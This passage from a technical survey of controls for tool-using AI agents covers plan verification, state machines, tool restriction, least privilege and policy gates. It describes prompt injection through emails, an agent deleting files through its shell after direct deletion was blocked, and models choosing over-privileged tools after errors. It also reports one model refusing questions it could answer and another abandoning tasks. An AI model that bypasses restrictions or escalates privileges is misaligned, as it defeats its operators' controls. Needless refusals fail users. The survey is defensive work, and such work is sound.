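Code can also check a plan before any tool runs. *PlanCompiler* (2026) describes a system that generates code from a plan only after the plan passes seven structural checks. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks plans against policy. A model writes each plan as a state machine with conditions on its transitions. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can never get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the policy.

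In one example, the model plans how to handle an airline cancellation. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if the result is 24 or less. Otherwise, it refuses. Dafny rejects the plan because it never checks whether the passenger has already flown. No tool has run yet, so the harness can return the error to the model and ask for a new plan, up to eight times.

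Checking the plans prevented few violations on its own in tests by He and colleagues, who ran GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. With unchecked plans, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations and Gemini 3 Flash committed 27. Checking the plans reduced these to 10 and 24, and adding a library of reusable, already verified sub-plans changed them to 12 and 22. The numbers stayed high because the model received the plan only as guidance and could still choose other tools, and because some plans went ahead after only part of the policy had been verified.

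Violations fell to zero once the harness also checked every tool call before running it. This result is largely guaranteed, because the harness blocks calls that break the same formal rules He and colleagues use to count violations. The rise in tasks completed without a violation is more informative, from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the harness blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan to find another way to proceed.

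With the full system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best of four alternatives. The cost per task rose from about $0.32 without controls to $0.80 because the model wrote a new plan every time the customer replied. These results come from one attempt per task, so they measure average success and rule violations but not run-to-run variance.

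### One tool per state

With a state machine, the model does not have to choose a path. Dhage built one for each of the two four-step tasks described earlier, on loan losses and contract clauses. The states for the loan task were loading the data, validating it, calculating the losses and writing a report, always in that order.

Each state offered the model a single tool, and the harness set `tool_choice` to "required". This setting, called forced tool choice, requires the response to be a tool call, so the model chose only the arguments. The harness then checked the output's type and structure, and retried a failed state a limited number of times before halting the run.

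Forced tool choice suits a step that must always happen. In the airline example, a state whose only tool is `cancel_reservation` would push the model to cancel even when the customer doesn't qualify. Code must therefore decide whether to cancel or refuse before the model reaches that state.

Dhage ran each combination of task and model 100 times without controls, 100 times with this first harness, and 100 times with a harness that also validated the agent's plan. The table shows the reproducibility rates, measured by comparing whole traces. The last two columns compare the final harness with no harness.

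| Task and model | No harness | First harness | With validated plan | Tokens | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 | −14.8% | −14.2% |
| Contract clauses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 | −16.7% | −24.7% |
| Loan losses, Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 | −15.9% | +47.0% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 | −16.5% | +41.4% |

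Under the first harness, reproducibility fell for both models on the contract task. Dhage examined each part of the traces separately and found that in successful runs, with or without the harness, reproducibility was at or near the maximum for tool sequences, states and outputs. The remaining variation was in the wording of the written plans. A model might write "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in the next, and the measure counted these as different traces.

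Dhage then required the model to write its plan as a structured list of states and tools, and rejected any list that did not match the state machine. The abstract reports a rate of 1.000 for all four combinations, but the results table shows 0.98 for Qwen on the loan task. In two of the 100 runs for that combination, the model failed to call its tool despite forced tool choice and the allowed retries.

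The agents' behavior improved less than these rates suggest. The final harness records a standard version of the plan instead of the model's own text, which removes differences in wording from the measurement even if the model is no more consistent. With four states in a fixed order and one tool for each, only one complete plan can match. The developers already knew that plan, so code could have written it without calling the model. A fairer test of the harness would exclude the plan's wording from all three sets of traces. The remaining gain would probably be small, since the other parts were already near the maximum. Average success also had little room to improve because it was at least 97% from the start.

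The evidence that the first harness changed anything is also weaker than Dhage reports. Dhage gives p-values of 0.038 for the fall from 0.79 to 0.68, 0.006 for the rise from 0.42 to 0.55, and below 0.001 for the fall from 0.56 to 0.38. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the harness had no effect. The usual test for two proportions, with 100 runs in each group, calculates

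$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/100}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. Its two-sided p-values are about 0.08, 0.07 and 0.01, so only the last change is significant at the 5% level. Dhage used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the runs between the two groups. If each shuffle identifies the commonest trace again, the two methods can give different answers. Any real effect would still mostly concern the wording of plans.

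The token savings came from the state machine. Plan validation used 2–5% more tokens than the first harness, which implies that the first harness alone saved 17–20%. Compared with the first harness, plan validation made Qwen 12% and 21% faster on the two tasks, but Gemma 24% and 15% slower. Dhage suggests that Gemma needed more attempts to write a valid plan, but did not count the attempts. That could be only part of the explanation, because the same figures imply that Gemma was already about a fifth slower under the first harness than with no harness.

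The study shows well how to trace variance to its source. It is weaker evidence of how much a state machine would help a current model on a branching task, because both models were small and both tasks had no branches.

### Repeating a run and replaying its log

In *R-LAM*, Sureshkumar (2026) also tested a harness that limits and records an agent's actions, but used "reproducible" in a different sense. The agent performed a five-step analysis of a breast cancer dataset, which ended with training and evaluating a simple statistical model. Sureshkumar compared a fixed script, an unrestricted agent and an agent inside the R-LAM harness, over 5 to 10 runs each, but did not name the language model.

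A run counted as reproducible if the harness could produce identical outputs by reading each step's saved output from a log, without performing the actions again. Such a replay will match the original no matter how much the agent would vary in a new run. The unrestricted agent scored zero because it had not saved a log.

All three versions reached the same final accuracy, 0.9877, and both agents chose the same sequence of steps. Sureshkumar nevertheless gave the unrestricted agent the worst possible score for variance, on a scale that allowed only 0 or 1. The fixed script kept no log either, yet it received the full score for replay, which doesn't fit the stated definition. The experiment shows that the log works, but Dhage's repeated fresh runs are better evidence about run-to-run variance.

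Logs are still useful for controlled comparisons. Sureshkumar changed one setting in the analysis and reused the saved results of every earlier step, so those steps could not introduce new differences. An airline could save the lookups from one cancellation and test several versions of the final decision on the same data.

### Letting code run the whole procedure

If every step follows known rules, the model can write a program once and take no part in running it. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with Claude Opus 4.5 in *Compiled AI*. Each program must pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known correct answers before it is used. If it fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

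The method completed 384 of 400 tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its arguments. The other 16 failed during the checks, before the programs went into use. The finished programs gave the same output every time, while calling the model directly at temperature zero gave reproducible results 95% of the time. Code with no model calls or other sources of randomness should be perfectly repeatable, so the comparison with correct answers matters more than the repeatability score.

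The approach pays off when the same work recurs. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens, and each direct call to the model took 552. The break-even point is

$$n^* = \frac{9{,}600}{552} \approx 17$$

uses. After 1,000 uses, the direct method would have consumed 57 times as many tokens.

Fixed rules work poorly for some steps. Trooskens and colleagues also extracted information from 5,680 scanned invoices with inconsistent layouts. Code that relied only on text patterns found 20.3% of the key fields correctly. Code that called the model for each extraction found 80.0%, the same as using the model directly. The code fixed the order of the steps, but the information the model extracted from an invoice could still vary.

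Such a difference can change the final decision. In another of their examples, a program decides whether a health insurer will pay for a drug. The model reads the patient's chart, and code approves the request if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the patient has a body mass index of at least 30 and an earlier treatment has failed. Suppose an earlier treatment has failed for a patient without diabetes, and the model extracts an index of 30.2 in one run and 29.2 in another. Both values are plausible enough to pass a range check, but the program approves the request in the first run and denies it in the second.

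People can also write the procedure themselves. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), experts at Alibaba define the workflow as source code, sometimes starting from a model's draft. The code determines every branch and calls the model only at set points, for example to summarize an error log.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on TravelPlanner, where an agent must write an itinerary that meets a customer's requirements and follows common-sense rules, such as returning to the starting city. With Claude Sonnet 4, 35.6% of the coded procedure's plans met every requirement, compared with 18.0% for ATLAS, a system of several cooperating agents, and 10.4% for a free loop. The procedure did worse than ATLAS on the customer's explicit requirements, such as a budget, with 336 violations to ATLAS's 265. Qiu and colleagues say they focused on the common-sense rules and expect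 more checks in the code to close the gap.

The coded procedure succeeded more often than the free loop, but its step count was not clearly less variable. It averaged 10.2 steps with a standard deviation of 0.7, while the free loop averaged 14.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Relative to the average, the procedure's standard deviation was slightly larger.

Other figures in the study are harder to trust. Qiu and colleagues count only 11 violations of common-sense rules in 1,000 plans, but their main table shows that just 54% of the plans satisfied all of those rules, so at least 450 must have broken one. They also gave the competing agents the same rules as written instructions, to test whether code worked better. They report a score of 37.2 for the coded procedure and 24.5 for the best competitor. The score is defined as the average of two rates, but the main table lists those rates as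 93% and 50% for the coded procedure, which would give a score of about 71. It is plausible that the coded procedure does better, but these numbers can't establish by how much.

Alibaba uses the method in production, including in a workflow that diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. Part of the diagnosis is saving a copy of the memory, which briefly freezes the program and delays any customers it is serving. The code now checks that the server has stopped receiving traffic before allowing the copy. By Alibaba's own count, incidents involving a copy from a server in active use fell from about six per quarter to zero.

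Qiu and colleagues measured coded workflows that were 87 to 332 lines long. More than 90% of the 53 workflows they tracked passed a basic test within five rounds of work between a person and an agent. Some of the rest took longer because the business rules contradicted each other. In tests on simulated science experiments, the method solved more tasks than a loop in which the model freely chose each step, but both failed on problems such as plant genetics, where the agent had to discover what to do next.

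A team can start without knowing the whole procedure. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes starting with agents and then extracting fixed workflows from traces of successful work. It gives rough figures for three stages. Agent-directed work is about 50% deterministic and uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. A structured workflow that calls a model only for interpretation or classification is about 90% deterministic and uses 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Fully coded work is 100% deterministic and uses no tokens.

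### Salesforce's scripted agents

Salesforce, which sells customer management software, has rebuilt its Agentforce product around a mixture of these designs. In the previous version, the model chose every step, and even a simple conversation took at least three model calls. In the new version, generally available since February 2026, developers write a script that combines fixed logic with instructions for the model, and the platform turns the script into a state machine. Code handles conditions, calculations and moves between states, while the model interprets requests and writes replies. In Salesforce's bank transfer example, code checks the accounts, the amount, the limit and the balance before making the transfer tool available to the model.

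In *Agentforce's Agent Script*, the Salesforce engineer Elijah ben Izzy explains that early versions relied heavily on prompts such as "do X, then Y, then Z", which became hard to trust once they controlled security or essential business operations. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* cites a report by The Information and quotes a marketing executive as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". According to Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Salesforce disputes that it was losing trust in the models and calls that conclusion an oversimplification.

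Salesforce's descriptions of its own product don't include measurements of run-to-run variance before and after the change. They do identify some ways a scripted agent can still vary. Code placed before the model's turn runs again after every tool call, so how often it runs can depend on what the model does. Salesforce warns developers not to change records in that code unless repeating the change is acceptable. It also tells them to have code, never the model, set the variable that makes a restricted tool available.

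A fixed rule can also be wrong. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes how the company's service agent began recommending competitors' software to customers. Salesforce strictly forbade it to mention any other company's product, but then the agent could no longer help customers connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company replaced the rule with a broader instruction to act in the customer's interest while remembering that the agent represented Salesforce.

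## Restricting which tools the agent sees and may call

Even in a free loop, where the model chooses every step, code decides which tools the agent has. The harness applies this decision twice: when it puts tool descriptions into the context, and when it runs or refuses a call that the model proposes. An airline could combine these two controls in four ways:

| | Harness runs the call | Harness refuses the call |
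|---|---|---|
| **Model sees the description** | A booking lookup that most conversations need | A cancellation tool that stays in the list while cancellations are suspended |
| **Model doesn't see the description** | A rarely used tool that the model can find by searching | A refund tool, for an agent that only answers questions about baggage |

### Why hiding a tool does not forbid it

A tool call is text the model generates, so it can name a tool that isn't in the list. The model may have read the name earlier in the conversation, or guessed it from a common pattern such as `delete_user`. If the harness looks up each name among all the company's functions, it will run the hidden tool.

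Some models call tools that are not in their list. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B six tools for each of 544 simulated tasks and made some tools return temporary errors. After an error, the model often called a tool that didn't exist. It did so in 96 tasks under ordinary instructions, and in 296 when each tool's description included a note on how powerful the tool was. Those calls did nothing because the names matched no function, but in a real company such a name might match a real function.

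A short check in the harness prevents the agent from running tools it isn't allowed to use. Before running any call, the harness compares the tool's name with the agent's list of allowed tools and returns an error if the name is missing. Iyer and Babu (2026) propose showing an agent only the tools it needs at each step in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. They assume such a check, because their protection fails if the software will run a tool outside the visible list.

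With the check in place, a short list also limits the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent reads, such as an email. An agent that only summarizes emails doesn't need tools to send, forward or delete them, and without those tools it can't carry out an injected instruction to do so.

Iyer and Babu tested this on simulated office tasks with a registry of 100 tools. They first replaced the language model with a program that followed an injected instruction whenever the necessary tool was visible. With all 100 tools visible, every attack succeeded. With a filter that showed only the next tool the task required, 25% of attacks did. None succeeded when the filter also withheld risky tools until a trusted step had authorized them, for example by confirming an email's recipient. The program completed every ordinary task in all three setups.

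With each filter, seven language models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same results. The results reflect the filters rather than the models, because 25% is exactly the share of tasks in which the simpler filter showed the dangerous tool too early. The protection also depends on where the authorization comes from. If an email's text could mark its recipient as confirmed, an attacker could unlock the tool.

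In a large company, the permitted tools also depend on who is using the agent. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that Alibaba Cloud runs between agents and their tools. The gateway identifies the user and applies the same permissions whether the agent lists, searches for or calls tools.

### Choosing and describing the tools

A developer can narrow a tool set in five steps:

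1. List the tools that each kind of task needs, and remove the rest.
2. Merge or rename tools that are easy to confuse.
3. Give each argument a type, a format or a fixed list of values.
4. Let code fill in identifiers that it already knows.
5. Load rarely used tools only when a task needs them.

Traces of earlier runs show which tools the agent used for each kind of task. They can miss tools needed for rare tasks, so someone who knows the work should check the list of allowed tools.

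According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the most common failures with large tool sets are choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) adds that vague descriptions become harder to tell apart as the number of tools grows.

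*JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model choosing between two tools, `get_all_countries` and `get_countries_list`. When a user asked for a list of countries for investment analysis, the model chose the general tool instead of the one for financial markets. It chose correctly once each description stated when to prefer that tool. The paper's method finds such confusions by comparing an agent's calls with correct ones, then edits the tool descriptions and the general instructions. It raised the share of calls with the right tool and arguments by 5–20% relative to other methods of improving prompts.

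The case for merging tools is weaker. If a developer merges the two notification tools and adds a `recipient_type` argument, the model still has to choose between a user and a channel. Ghoshal and colleagues left tools separate because production systems usually depend on fixed names. Li and colleagues turn each existing Alibaba function into exactly one tool to reduce ambiguity. A tool that reads records should stay separate from one that changes them, so that the harness can permit reading without also permitting changes.

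A tool's design can also limit the effect of a single mistake. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo et al., 2026) describes CodeGen, an agent that the Brazilian software company Zup built for its developers. Models that rewrote whole files tended to leave parts out, so CodeGen's editing tool accepts only a file name, the text to find and its replacement. In the team's experience, improving tool descriptions, arguments and error messages made the agent more reliable than adjusting prompts did, but the paper reports no measurements of this.

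### Narrowing the arguments

The arguments an agent passes to its tools tend to vary more between runs than the sequence of tools it calls. In the repeated runs described earlier, Yagubyan found differences in search queries, date formats and the wording of messages. Argument consistency ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4o to 0.81 for GPT-4.1-mini, although the differences between models were not statistically significant.

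A schema, which is a formal description of the arguments a tool accepts, can remove some of this variation. An airline could give its cancellation tool the following schema:

```json
{
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reservation_id": {"enum": ["A7K2QX", "M3P9TR"]},
      "reason": {"enum": ["change_of_plan", "health", "weather", "other"]}
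    },
    "required": ["reservation_id", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The word `enum` introduces a fixed list of values. Here, code has filled the first list with the logged-in customer's reservations, so the model can't cancel another passenger's trip. If the customer has only one reservation, code can supply the reservation number and leave the argument out of the schema. The model picks the same value from the second list for "my plans changed" and "I can't travel that week" if it interprets them the same way.

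Some services can force the model's output to fit the schema. Anthropic calls this strict mode. The harness should still check the arguments, since it may receive calls from a model or service that doesn't guarantee a match.

A schema controls the form of an argument but doesn't ensure that the value is correct. The model can still choose the wrong one of the customer's two reservations, or classify an illness as a change of plan. A schema also can't express conventions, such as when to include an optional argument. Anthropic recommends showing these conventions by adding one to five sample calls to the tool's definition. In its internal tests, these examples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%.

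Filling in identifiers with code should reduce variance because the model no longer generates them. How much this helps depends on how often the agent got them wrong before, which a team can count in its own traces.

### How extra tools affect accuracy

Even one unnecessary tool can make a model less useful. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 questions that they could answer without tools, such as "Which planet is closest to the Sun?". They then asked the same questions but gave the models a related tool that couldn't provide the answer, such as one for looking up astronomical data. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

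The table below shows the results for each model. The last column comes from a further test with an added instruction that tools are optional and do not limit the questions a model may answer.

| Model | Correct without tool | Correct with unnecessary tool | Called the unnecessary tool | Correct with tool and added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
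| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Calling the wrong tool explains only part of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely called the tool but often stopped answering. Without tools, it correctly identified an anemometer, but with a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were nearly unaffected, so a team needs to test its own model.

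The added instruction brought the average back to 88.0%, but it made some models worse at tasks that needed the tool. GPT-OSS 20B called a necessary tool in 94.4% of cases without the instruction and in 72.4% with it. Removing an unnecessary tool avoids this trade-off. The experiment tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier, with only one tool at a time, so it doesn't show how current models respond to larger sets of tools.

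A model given many tools may fail to call any. When Li and colleagues increased the number of Alibaba Cloud tools in the context, the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. The model also chose the wrong tool more often and produced more malformed calls. In a separate test on a public set of tools, Qwen3.6-plus chose the correct tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% of the time from 640.

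Anthropic's current documentation page *Tool search tool* says that Claude's ability to choose the right tool declines beyond 30–50 tools. The page covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 but gives no separate threshold for each. The 30–50 range is a rule of thumb, and 20 near-identical tools could be harder to choose among than 60 distinct ones.

### Loading tools on demand

An agent that needs hundreds of tools can't keep all their descriptions in view without a cost. Anthropic gives the example of a setup with 58 tools from five services, including GitHub and Slack, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything. Its tool search works as follows:

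1. The developer sends all the tool definitions with each request and marks the rarely used ones as deferred.
2. The model's context initially contains only the search tool and the tools that are not deferred.
3. When the model needs another tool, it writes a search query.
4. Anthropic's servers compare the query with the names, descriptions and arguments of the tools, and add up to five matching definitions to the context by default.
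5. The model calls one of the tools it has found.

Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most frequently used tools visible to the agent. Deferring a tool hides it only until a search finds it, so a tool that the agent must never use should be left out of the request.

In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. It removed a similar share of each model's errors, 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5. Both models date from 2025, so current models may gain more or less.

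Search adds a new way to fail, because the right tool may not be among the results. The chance that the model calls it is

$$P(\text{called}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{called} \mid \text{shown})$$

For 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools, the gateway's search included the right tool in its 15 results 98.2% of the time, and Qwen3.6-plus called the right tool 81.6% of the time. When the search had found the right tool, the model therefore called it about 83% of the time. Nine out of ten errors happened after the search had succeeded, so clearer tool descriptions would probably help this gateway more than a better search.

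A longer list of results is more likely to include the right tool but gives the model more to choose from. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measure this trade-off by comparing a search with random selection. If a search shows $K$ of $N$ tools, and only one is right, a random selection would include it with probability $K/N$. If the search includes it with probability $P_{\text{obs}}$, its score in bits is

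$$\log_2\left(\frac{P_{\text{obs}}}{K/N}\right)$$

Each extra bit means the search is twice as good relative to chance. With 370 tools, a fixed list of 50 included the right one 90.8% of the time, a score of about 2.7 bits. A small learned program that chose the list's length for each request included it 90.3% of the time with an average of 7.4 tools, a score of about 5.5 bits.

Shorter lists also helped the model choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time with lists of varying length and 87.1% with a fixed list of five. But in a test with 3,251 tools, the fixed list included the right tool slightly more often overall, 64.7% of the time against 61.9%. The varying list did better only when the search ranked the right tool below fifth, where a list of five cannot include it.

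### Accuracy is not variance

These studies of tool numbers mostly measure accuracy. Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition, so they couldn't measure how much a model's answers varied between runs. The fall from 98.2% to 63.5% is far too large to be due to chance, but some of their smaller findings could be. They also repeated the questions after an earlier, successful use of the tool in the same conversation. This time, 410 answers that had become wrong when the tool was added were right, and 232 that had stayed right were wrong. Some of these answers might have changed on a second run even without the earlier tool use.

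A rise in average accuracy also does not show how variance changed. If Claude Opus 4 had succeeded at every task with the same probability $p$, the variance of a single result, $p(1-p)$, would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.19 when accuracy rose from 49% to 74%. But if the agent had always failed the same 51% of tasks, and search had let it always solve about half of them, there would have been no run-to-run variance before or after.

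Yagubyan ran each task ten times, but always with the same ten tools. A brief literature search found no study that compares the variance across repeated runs of the same tasks with a small and a large tool set. A team can make this comparison with the measures described earlier, especially pass^k and tool sequence similarity.

Fewer tools leave fewer possible sequences of calls, which should make an agent more consistent. Loading tools on demand may reduce that consistency. The Alibaba gateway's search uses fixed rules and no language model, but the agent's model still writes the query. The model may search for "refund" in one run and "return payment" in the next, and see different tools as a result. Code that loads the same tools for every request of a known type avoids this variation.

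### When the agent lacks the right tool

A tool list that is too short also causes failures. An airline agent without a cancellation tool can't help a passenger who is entitled to cancel. It may give up, try an unsuitable tool or write that it has cancelled the booking when it hasn't. A tool that passes the conversation to a person gives it a better option, and developers can review each use of that tool to see which tools might be missing.

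A filter that works well on most tasks can still withhold a tool that some of them need. Iyer and Babu's filter plans a route to the goal by minimizing

$$\sum_i c_i + \lambda \sum_i r_i$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of step $i$, set to 1, and $r_i$ is its risk. The risk is 0 for a tool that only reads, 1 for a reversible change and 4 for an irreversible or external action such as sending an email. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a high-risk action counts as only two extra steps. The filter sometimes planned a risky shortcut instead of a longer route through the necessary authorization, and then refused to show the unauthorized tool. As a result, half of the tasks that required authorization failed. With $\lambda = 2$, a high-risk action counted as eight extra steps and none of them failed.

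When an on-demand search finds no match in Anthropic's system, it returns an empty list rather than an error, so the model may conclude that the agent has no such tool. Anthropic recommends writing tool descriptions with words that users would use, and listing the available tool categories in the standing instructions. Li and colleagues found that search worked poorly for requests that contained little more than an identifier. When code used rules about the company's products to rewrite unclear queries, the accuracy of the recommended tools rose from 80.8% to 99.7%.

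For some work, nobody can list the necessary tools in advance. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Tools* that this is true of scientific research, where a new question may require a calculation that nobody has programmed. Their system writes a missing tool during the task, tests it and saves it for later. This gives up much of the control that a fixed list provides, because the model can extend what the agent is able to do, and the agent may have different tools the next time it runs the same task.

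### Blocked abilities that return through another tool

Removing a tool doesn't remove an ability if another tool can do the same thing. Zup's developers found this while building CodeGen. They could block the agent from deleting files directly, but it could still delete them through its shell, which runs any command a person could type into a terminal.

Pinto and colleagues concluded that a restriction has to cover every tool that can produce the same effect. Zup's developers can now disable the shell, block particular commands or require a person to approve each one. CodeGen also logs every command.

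Blocking particular commands is the least dependable of these options. A filter that rejects the standard deletion command may not stop a short Python program that deletes the same file. Running the shell under an account without permission to delete those files is safer, because the operating system then blocks the deletion whatever command the agent uses. Replit's separation of its databases similarly limits what the agent can reach.

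The same question comes up when a model writes a program that calls several tools. In Anthropic's version of this feature, developers specify which tools the program may call. Each call still runs on the developer's own system, so the harness can apply its usual permissions.

### Choosing more powerful tools than necessary

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose a narrow tool or a more powerful one when either can do the job. They wrote 544 simulated tasks, each with three limited-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but the limited tools could return temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

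In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The limited tools use the normal personnel system, which checks and logs the change. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the database and skips the checks.

Yang and colleagues measured how often an agent used a powerful tool within five turns while at least one adequate limited tool remained untried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this behavior more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five tasks, but it switched to a powerful tool after trying one limited tool in 13 more tasks, and after trying two in another 35.

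Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 with eight models. They also ran the three smaller models with no tool failures, for comparison. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 70.4% of tasks when the limited tools failed on the first call, and in 8.1% when nothing failed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rates were 87.7% and 6.1%.

They then tried two ways of discouraging the powerful tools. One was a label in each description that gave the tool's level of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The other was an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry failed tools before using more powerful ones. The results for Qwen3.5-397B were:

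| Condition | Used a powerful tool before trying all limited ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label or instruction | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Label | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. When asked to publish an article, the model without labels tried one limited tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried each of the three limited tools once before switching. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

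Adding notes on each tool's typical response time to the descriptions raised DeepSeek-v3.2's premature use of powerful tools from 18.6% to 30.7%, even though the notes had nothing to do with privilege. The two studies also got different rates for Llama-3.1-8B on the same 544 tasks, 55.9% and 12.9%, perhaps because the order of the tools and the software running the model differed. A rate measured in one setup may therefore not hold in another.

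An agent that rarely uses powerful tools may still leave most tasks unfinished. Without labels or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in 7.9% of tasks but completed only 19.9%. It usually failed because it tried each limited tool once, received three errors and stopped. The instruction raised the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool from 11.9% to 30.0%.

Code can deal with the cause more directly by automatically retrying failed calls. In Parkinson and colleagues' test, every limited tool worked on the second call, so a single retry by the harness would have kept all these errors out of the model's context. Automatic retries are suitable for lookups and other actions that are safe to repeat, but they are dangerous for a refund, because the first attempt may have gone through even though the connection failed.

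If the limited tools are always enough, the developer should remove the powerful ones and have the harness refuse calls to them. If an occasional task needs a powerful tool, the harness can make it available after a person approves it, and withdraw it when the task ends.

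## Writing policies that code can decide

An airline agent needs `cancel_reservation` for passengers who are entitled to cancel, so the airline can't remove the tool. Code has to decide whether to allow each call, so someone must first turn the written cancellation policy into a rule that code can apply.

### From a sentence to a rule

The first step is to list every fact the policy mentions and find out where code can read it.

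| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| Time of booking, cabin, insurance | Reservation record |
| Whether the passenger has flown part of the trip, or the airline has cancelled a flight | Flight status records |
| Current time | Server clock |
| Reason for cancelling | Only the conversation |

The customer's reason is the difficult fact to establish. If the model passes it as an argument, it might pass "health" in some runs when the customer said "change of plan". *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) lists acting on a user's unverified claim among the ways customer service agents break policy. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a gate that takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's statements. An airline could also have the customer pick a reason on a form and store the answer. A form can't prove that the customer is ill, so an airline that wants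 proof needs a person to look at the doctor's note.

The rule then looks like this:

```
function check_cancellation(reservation_id, now):
    r = read_reservation(reservation_id)
    reason = read_reason_form(reservation_id)

    if r.any_flight_flown:
        return TRANSFER, "Part of this trip has been flown. Transfer to a person."

    if now - r.booked_at <= 24 hours:                return ALLOW
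    if r.airline_cancelled_flight:                   return ALLOW
    if r.cabin == "business":                        return ALLOW
    if r.insured and reason in {"health","weather"}: return ALLOW

    return REJECT, "Booked over 24 hours ago, economy, no insured reason.
                    Explain this to the customer. Do not retry."
```

The customer who booked an uninsured economy ticket three days ago fails all four tests, so the code returns the rejection. Whoever writes the code must also settle questions that the prose left open, such as whether a booking exactly 24 hours old still qualifies and which time zone applies.

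The harness adds the rejection message to the context, so the message should state which facts led to the rejection and what the agent can do next. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that returns such explanations. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68.

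### The information a rule depends on

Some rules need only the proposed call, while others need a history of what the agent has done and read.

| Information needed | Example |
|---|---|
| The call's arguments | A booking may have at most five passengers |
| The current database record | Nobody may cancel a trip after flying part of it |
| The order of earlier actions | The agent must check the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker |
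| A running total | The agent may refund at most $2,000 a day |
| The origin of the data | An email based on both an untrusted document and a secret file may not leave the company |

The warehouse rule comes from *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests of whether agents follow procedures. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a more detailed rule about order, which lets a coding agent publish its changes only if a security scan has passed since its last edit. In their example, the agent wrote a search feature that let attackers run their own database commands. The ordinary tests passed, but the rule blocked publication because the agent hadn't run the scan. The scan found the flaw, and the agent fixed the code, passed the scans and published it.

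To enforce a daily spending cap, code has to keep a total that persists between runs, and check and update it in one atomic step. Suppose agents have refunded $1,900 of a $2,000 limit, and two of them propose an $80 refund at the same moment. If the code reads the total for both calls before updating it for either, both refunds go through and the total reaches $2,060.

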